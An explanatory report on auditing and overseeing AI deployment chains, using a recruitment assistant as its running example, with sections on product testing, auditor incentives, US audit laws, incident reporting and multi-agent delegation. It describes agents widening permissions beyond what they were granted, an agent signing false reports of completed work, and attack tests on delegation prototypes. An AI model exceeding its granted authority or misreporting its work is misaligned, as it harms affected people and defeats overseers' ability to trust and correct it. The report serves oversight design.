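If the product is on sale, a tester can check it without relying on the software firm's honesty. A consumer group found the Kumma bear's faults this way. The developer, or someone it hires, could open an ordinary account with the software firm and upload invented CVs with and without career breaks.

The number of CVs a tester needs depends on the size of the fault. Suppose the assistant recommends 70% of applicants without a break and 50% of those with one. With about 90 CVs of each kind, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the second figure were 68%, the tester would need about 8,400 of each for the same chance. Product tests therefore take little work when confirming a large fault that someone has described, but a lot when looking for small ones.

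Such a test could also show the developer which account the product runs on and which instructions the software firm added. If one of the invented applicants has a unique name, the developer can search its own traffic for that name to find the matching request. On Amazon's Bedrock, AWS would have to do the search, if it had kept the text.

Tests work only if the software firm doesn't recognise them, since it could otherwise give the tester a better version. A new account also has the firm's default settings, not the employer's. To test what the employer does, someone would have to apply for its jobs with invented CVs. Researchers who study discrimination have long done this, but it deceives recruiters and wastes their time, so a developer would need a serious suspicion to justify it.

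### An experiment with factory auditors

An independent auditor can ask for the records and settings that a customer never sees. But the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient to get hired again. The strongest evidence on this problem comes from factories, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI deployers.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost up to 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

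The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. They also sent technical staff from engineering colleges on unannounced visits to both groups to repeat some measurements. The staff visited soon after the auditor, so the two readings should have been similar.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
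| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, regardless of the result in the first year |
| Repeat measurements used to monitor auditors | None | A random 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

In the second year, auditors' pay under the new rules also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

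Under the old rules, auditors often reported that a plant had only just passed. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. A developer could look for the same pattern in the reports it receives. If firms had to report error rates above 2%, and a surprising number reported 1.9%, the developer could check those firms first.

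The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't simply be due to better auditors. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

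Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules only as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on each other. If a plant can choose its auditor, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks a few readings. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can secretly pay the auditor for a good result. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

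The reform also did nothing about plants that submitted no audit, since better auditors only help with reports that somebody makes. Each year, roughly 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted none, much the same as under the old rules, though some of these plants may not have needed an audit.

### What an audit of AI deployers would need

Copying the Gujarat rules would require someone other than the software firm to choose the auditor. The developer could do it, but it earns money from the firm and might prefer a reassuring answer. A regulator or an industry body would be more independent, and could pay the auditors from a pool funded by a small fee on every firm. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat experiment, so it doesn't show whether companies would accept such a fee.

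A second auditor would also have to repeat part of each audit. In Gujarat, half of the repeat visits under the new rules took place within ten days of the auditor's visit, and both parties measured the same pollutants at the same spot. But an AI product can change completely in ten days. The second auditor would need the same model version, system prompt, settings and test CVs, so the software firm or the host would have to preserve the audited version until the second auditor had finished. Because models can give different answers to the same question, the auditors should compare averages over many CVs rather than single scores.

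Agreeing on what to measure would be harder. Particulates had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but no general limit exists on how many qualified applicants an assistant may reject. The auditors could compare how the assistant treats CVs with and without career breaks, but only if somebody had already thought to check for them.

The regulator also needs to know which companies to audit, and to act on what it learns. Gujarat's regulator had no definitive list of plants that needed an audit, so the researchers started with 633 and removed those that didn't qualify. A developer's list of deployers would probably be much worse. The regulator could, however, close a plant or cut off its electricity. A developer can suspend the software firm's account, but not easily if a host holds the contract.

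### Whom the new American laws cover

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The audits don't extend to deployers. A pre-signing version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law's safety rules and its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so they don't include unfair CV scores.

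In that version, the developer also chooses and pays its own auditor. The developer can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules are sensible, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. The bill leaves out most of what Gujarat changed and doesn't require anyone to repeat the measurements.

The laws on the most advanced models in two other states, California and New York, require no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's bill originally required one, but legislators dropped the requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would make large developers hire government-licensed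 auditors, so it too would leave out deployers.

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state, may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Neither law requires a developer or deployer to get an audit, but an audit can reduce a company's liability for harm. The software firm might buy one for that reason, and a developer could require one by contract.

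Another California law, SB 1119, may cover some companies that build on other companies' models. It requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Whether it covers a company like FoloToy depends on how the law defines an operator. A New York City law, which the city began enforcing in 2023, is closer to the recruitment case. It allows employers to use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

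### Reports that bypass the deployer

A recruiter, an engineer at the software firm or an outside researcher may know about a fault that the firm wants to hide. If they can write directly to the developer, the firm can no longer keep the fault secret by itself. Suppose 25 recruiters use the assistant, and each has a 2% chance of reporting the fault. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. But if their employer has told them all not to report it, that chance may be close to zero.

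The Illinois bill would require developers of the largest models to publish, with each new model, a way for people to contact them. That could become a direct channel to the developer, although the bill doesn't require anyone to answer. The bill would also let members of the public report the most serious incidents to the state.

Employees need protection too, because their employer can fire them. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who reveal significant health and safety risks from the most advanced models, as the California Governor's Office (2025) explains. In Illinois, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But this process covers only the developer's own staff, so it doesn't protect an engineer at the software firm, who is more likely to know about a hidden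 setting in the recruitment assistant.

Researchers can find a flaw before it harms anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes a *flaw*, a condition in the system that could lead to harm, from an *incident*, an event that caused harm or nearly did. For example, a researcher finds a flaw by showing with invented CVs that the model marks down career breaks. The paper suggests that experts may need a separate channel for such findings, because ordinary users can't discover some of them and complaints about the product could bury them.

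Direct reports can also be false. A rival might invent a fault, and an employer that wants a refund might exaggerate one. Researchers' reports can be easier to check because they can include the test that revealed the flaw. The developer can then run the test instead of having to trust the sender.

In early 2026, efforts to standardise what such reports contain were still new, and according to the paper, it might be hard to get companies to adopt the standards.

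### Shared incident databases

A developer could also learn from faults that people have reported elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database accept submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that the AI Incident Database contains more than 2,000 reports and covers actual harms from AI systems in use, but not near misses or vulnerabilities.

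Researchers have used these databases to classify incidents and draw attention to risks, but the databases seem less useful for fixing a particular product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that the entries often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that industry and government have given the databases little support. In 2024, most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database came from civil society. The paper contrasts the AI Incident Database with an American database of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, professional organisations and engineers.

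In a long chain, a database entry may also name only the product. If someone reports the recruitment assistant, the developer of its model could search for the model and not find the report. A field for the model and its version would help, if the person reporting knows them.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information on risks, harms and safeguards with governments, independent experts and each other. Only developers that contribute would receive what the others send, which would give companies a reason to take part. The existing databases mostly lack such an incentive. More commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trained its model, would go only to the government.

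The same rule could apply to software firms, so that only firms that report their own faults get warnings about other firms' faults. But a firm that hides its faults would then miss the warnings, and its customers' applicants would suffer. It would be better to send urgent warnings to every firm and keep only the detailed analysis for firms that report.

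## What changes when AI agents delegate to other agents?

The oversight methods described so far work best when someone can list the companies in the chain. The employer chose the software firm, which chose the host, and there is a contract for each choice. An *AI agent*, a system that pursues a goal with little supervision, can add companies to the chain by itself. If the recruitment assistant delegates a single task to another company's agent, it forms a new chain while the product is running, and no contract lists the companies in it.

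### A chain that forms during use

Suppose the software firm wants the assistant to check references but has no tool for this, so it lets the assistant find one. The assistant could use Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol for exchanging tasks between agents from different companies.

1. The assistant reads the *agent cards* of several reference-checking services. A card describes what an agent can do and what it charges.
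2. It picks a service and sends that service's agent the applicant's name and her two referees.
3. The reference agent writes the questions but hires a third company's agent to contact the referees.
4. The contact agent emails them, and the answers return by the same route.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) points out that every handover is a new request from a new caller. The contact agent therefore sees only the reference agent and may never learn which employer is hiring. A developer that runs the assistant's model can see the answer that comes back, but not how the other two agents, which may run on other developers' models, got it.

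This is a version of Schnurr's scenario C, in which a system combines several specialised agents, each with its own model, and calls outside services while it runs. The software firm would struggle to get a written agreement from the operator of such a service, who may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr leaves open whether Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers these services. The article exempts most free and open-source suppliers, but many web services are free without being open source. Schnurr recommends applying the article's duty to share information only to suppliers with a direct contract about the high-risk system. In that case, the reference service's operator would probably not have to give the software firm any information.

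He also notes that agents working together may behave in ways that none of their models would alone, so testing each model separately isn't enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that an agent might recruit another agent that is untrustworthy.

Many current systems are less open than this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation in today's multi-agent systems as hard-coded and highly constrained. If an engineer decides in advance which agents work together, the software firm can still list them.

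### Attestations and stopping points

Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way for agents to hire each other and remain accountable. It is a design, and they haven't built or tested it. In the recruitment case, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before the work starts, the assistant and the reference agent agree on what counts as a finished check, how the reference agent will report progress and who may see the applicant's data.
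2. The reference agent monitors the contact agent, because the assistant has no contract with it.
3. The reference agent writes a short report on the contact agent's work, signs it cryptographically and sends it to the assistant. Such a signed statement is an *attestation*. With the final result, the reference agent also hands over the contact agent's own attestation.
4. The assistant checks the reference agent's work, and then whether the reference agent properly checked the contact agent's. A trusted third party could certify that the reference agent is good at such checks.
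5. A permanent record shows who delegated what to whom.

Each company is liable under its contract to the party that hired it, even when a subcontractor caused the loss. If the contact agent causes a loss, the assistant's side claims against the reference service, which then claims against the contact agent's company.

In a long chain, the person at the start can't be expected to check every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest *liability firebreaks*, points set in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. With a firebreak before any contact with outsiders, either the reference service would have to accept liability for the contact agent's emails, or its agent would have to ask the recruiter before hiring anyone.

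This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because an injured party could claim against one known company without having to identify the rest. But software can't pay damages, so the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability, and a small company might take on more liability than it could pay. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to put money in escrow before they start work.

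If the assistant checks 40 applicants a day and stops three times for each to ask the recruiter for approval, the recruiter gets 120 requests and will soon approve them without reading. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this risk and would interrupt people only for uncertain or critical tasks.

Their rules for disputes also suit customers better than applicants. A task counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within an agreed period, and a mistake found later only lowers the agent's reputation score. In the earlier timeline, the employer took 42 days to recognise the fault, and the period could have ended by then. A rejected applicant couldn't start a challenge because she isn't the customer.

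Existing protocols don't support much of this yet. According to Tomašev and colleagues, A2A accepts a task as complete without further verification and has no standard place for a chain of signatures. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, has no mechanism for liability.

### Permissions that narrow at each step

An agent that delegates to another should pass on only the permissions the task needs. Suppose the employer lets the assistant read CVs and email the referees whom applicants have listed. The assistant lets the reference agent email two named referees. The reference agent lets the contact agent email each of them once, before Friday. The contact agent can then do only what all three sets of permissions allow.

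*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, states the general rule that an agent has only the permissions that everyone in its delegation chain holds. If anyone further up withdraws a permission, everyone below loses it too.

One way to do this is with a *Macaroon*, a digital token that any holder can restrict further without going back to the issuer. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents, explains why OAuth, the most widely used system for granting access, fits less well. Only the issuing server can narrow an OAuth token, and when an agent exchanges one token for another, the new token has no record of the original chain.

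Deciding what the restrictions should be is harder. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system built on Macaroons, starts from the problem that no finite list of permissions can capture everything people might ask for in ordinary language. For example, "Check her references" may or may not include phoning her current boss. CAPMAS therefore treats the choice as a search for suitable permissions, which will sometimes return the wrong ones.

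The receiving agent must also check that the permissions have narrowed. Donno and colleagues built a prototype in which an invented health insurance claim passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. They attacked the prototype in 15 ways, such as impersonating a sender or reusing an old request, and it rejected 14 of the attacks.

The remaining attack gave the hospital's agent an extra permission, to approve the reimbursement. The check verified which agents were in the chain and where it ended, but not whether each had passed on less authority than it received. Donno and colleagues tested this check in isolation, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have beaten the whole system. All four participants also knew the chain in advance, which makes verification easier than when the chain forms during use.

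### Following one failed action back up the chain

Suppose the contact agent emails an applicant's current manager, who didn't know she was looking for another job. The applicant complains to the employer, which asks someone to investigate.

The investigator first needs to know which agents took part. An *agent identifier* is a unique name linked to a cryptographic key, so that others can verify the agent's signature. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed system for agents from different organisations, each log entry records the agent and the model behind it. The model's name would help its developer find the complaint. But one operator can invent many agents, so an identifier is of little use unless somebody controls who can register.

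The investigator also needs log entries that refer to each other. They should help her answer questions *SARC* lists about any action, such as who requested it, which agent carried it out and under whose authority. The table shows three invented entries that are linked in this way.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow ID (the whole job) | W58 | W58 | W58 |
| Span ID (this step) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
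| Parent span ID (the step before) | None | 1 | 2 |
| Caller | Recruiter's account | Assistant | Reference agent |
| Agent called | Assistant | Reference agent | Contact agent |
| Task | Assess a shortlisted applicant | Check two references | Ask her managers about her work |
| Permissions | Read CV; email listed referees | Email listed referees | Email any manager at her employers |
| Outcome | Assessment finished | References received | Three emails sent |

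The investigator works backwards from the email:

1. The email carries the number W58, which leads to entry 3 in the log of the contact agent's company. The contact agent had permission to email any manager, so it did what it was told.
2. Entry 3 gives step 2 as its parent. Entry 2 shows that the reference agent had permission to email only the listed referees, so it passed on more than it had.
3. Entry 2 gives step 1 as its parent, and entry 1 shows that the recruiter had authorised only the listed referees too.

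The fault therefore lies with the reference agent. The investigator can ask the agent's company which model it runs on, and that model's developer can test whether the model widens permissions in other products.

This would be much harder without the parent numbers. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the log shows that one agent fetched sensitive data but not that another agent had started the task. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) claims to prove that audit logs and records of what caused what aren't enough, in general, to identify everything done under one delegation. For example, if the contact agent is serving 50 customers at once, the time of an email doesn't show whose permission the agent used to send it.

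The permissions must also stay intact as agents pass them on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that intermediate agents may discard or summarise what the human approved. An entry that said only "contact references" would have hidden the mistake.

### A signature doesn't make a statement true

A valid signature shows whose key signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the statement is true, so the signature would still be valid if the reference agent signed "both references confirmed" without contacting anyone.

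In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues demonstrated a related problem by letting the hospital's agent, which the others trusted, raise the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000. The participants protected the authorisation with a shared key, so the agent could use it to produce fresh evidence for the new amount. The altered request passed the checks on its sender, integrity and path. A signature made with a key that only the original authoriser held would expose this change, but not a false statement by the authoriser.

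*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) requires both companies to sign the record when one company's agent hires another's. If only the hired agent's company signs, someone who steals its key can falsely claim that somebody else hired the agent. In a trial on a local machine, all 30 genuine tasks passed verification, and the verifier rejected a claim made with only the hired side's key. The average task took 813 milliseconds instead of 771, about 5% longer, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

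Two signatures don't help if the two companies collude, as Liu and Yu acknowledge, and Tirole's contractor and subcontractor would have good reason to. Liu and Yu's design also depends on a register that admits only authorised companies, which somebody would have to run. The design records what an agent released, but not whether the content was accurate or safe. To find out whether the references were real, someone would have to phone a few referees, much as the second auditors in Gujarat repeated a sample of measurements.

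### Who may read all of the record?

Three different companies may hold the three entries in the example. ATI would have each organisation keep its own log, in which every entry includes a hash of the previous one. Editing an entry later, or deleting one from the middle, breaks the sequence of hashes. This makes each log harder to falsify but doesn't give the investigator access to it.

ATI also stores the details of each request only as hashes. This protects the applicant's data, but it means an investigator can only check whether a copy of the details obtained elsewhere matches the hashes. The design also doesn't yet record who delegated to whom, which is the information she needs most.

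If each company had an 80% chance of handing over its entry, she would get all three about 51% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for forwarded reports. The missing entry could easily be an important one, such as entry 2, without which she couldn't tell whether the assistant or the reference agent had widened the permission. The reference service has reasons to withhold that entry, since it shows the service's mistake and names its supplier. All three logs must also still exist when she asks.

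*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) concludes that when two organisations dispute whether an agent had authority to act, a neutral third party must be able to verify the record without trusting either. That party would still need a right to see the record. The software firm could secure this by letting the assistant hire only agents whose companies had agreed to keep linked entries for a year and open them to a named investigator after a complaint. This would leave fewer agents to choose from, but restore some of what a contract normally provides.

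### Public documents describe actions better than remedies

Even a complete record shows only what happened. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined whether public documents about AI agents also explain how someone could stop, correct or challenge an action. They chose 63 documents released since 2020: 46 research papers and 17 others, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. A single coder recorded how clearly each document described various functions.

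| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A checkpoint before an important action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest the result | 1 | 28 | 34 |

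Under the rules, retrying a failed task didn't count as a means of recovery, and a feedback form counted as a way to contest a result only if the document also described a review. The middle column is large because many documents mention recovery or complaints without explaining how they work. The one clear case of contestability came from work on AI design in general, not from a document about a running agent.

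Nobody else has repeated the coding. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents for their technical detail, so the counts don't describe agents in general. A company may have a complaints process that its technical documents never mention, and researchers have little reason to discuss complaints in their papers. The 17 other documents showed a similar pattern, with nine clear descriptions of traces, none of recovery and one of contestability, but that is a small group. The audit is good evidence that outsiders can learn more about what agents do than about how to put things right, but it can't show how many agents lack these safeguards.

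The harm to the applicant can't be undone, because nobody can make her manager forget the email. Shi and DiFranzo argue that actions like this need the strongest checks beforehand. They also recommend giving affected people an identifier for the action, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to request a correction. The applicant never used the assistant and has no access to its logs, so these details would need to be in the email itself.
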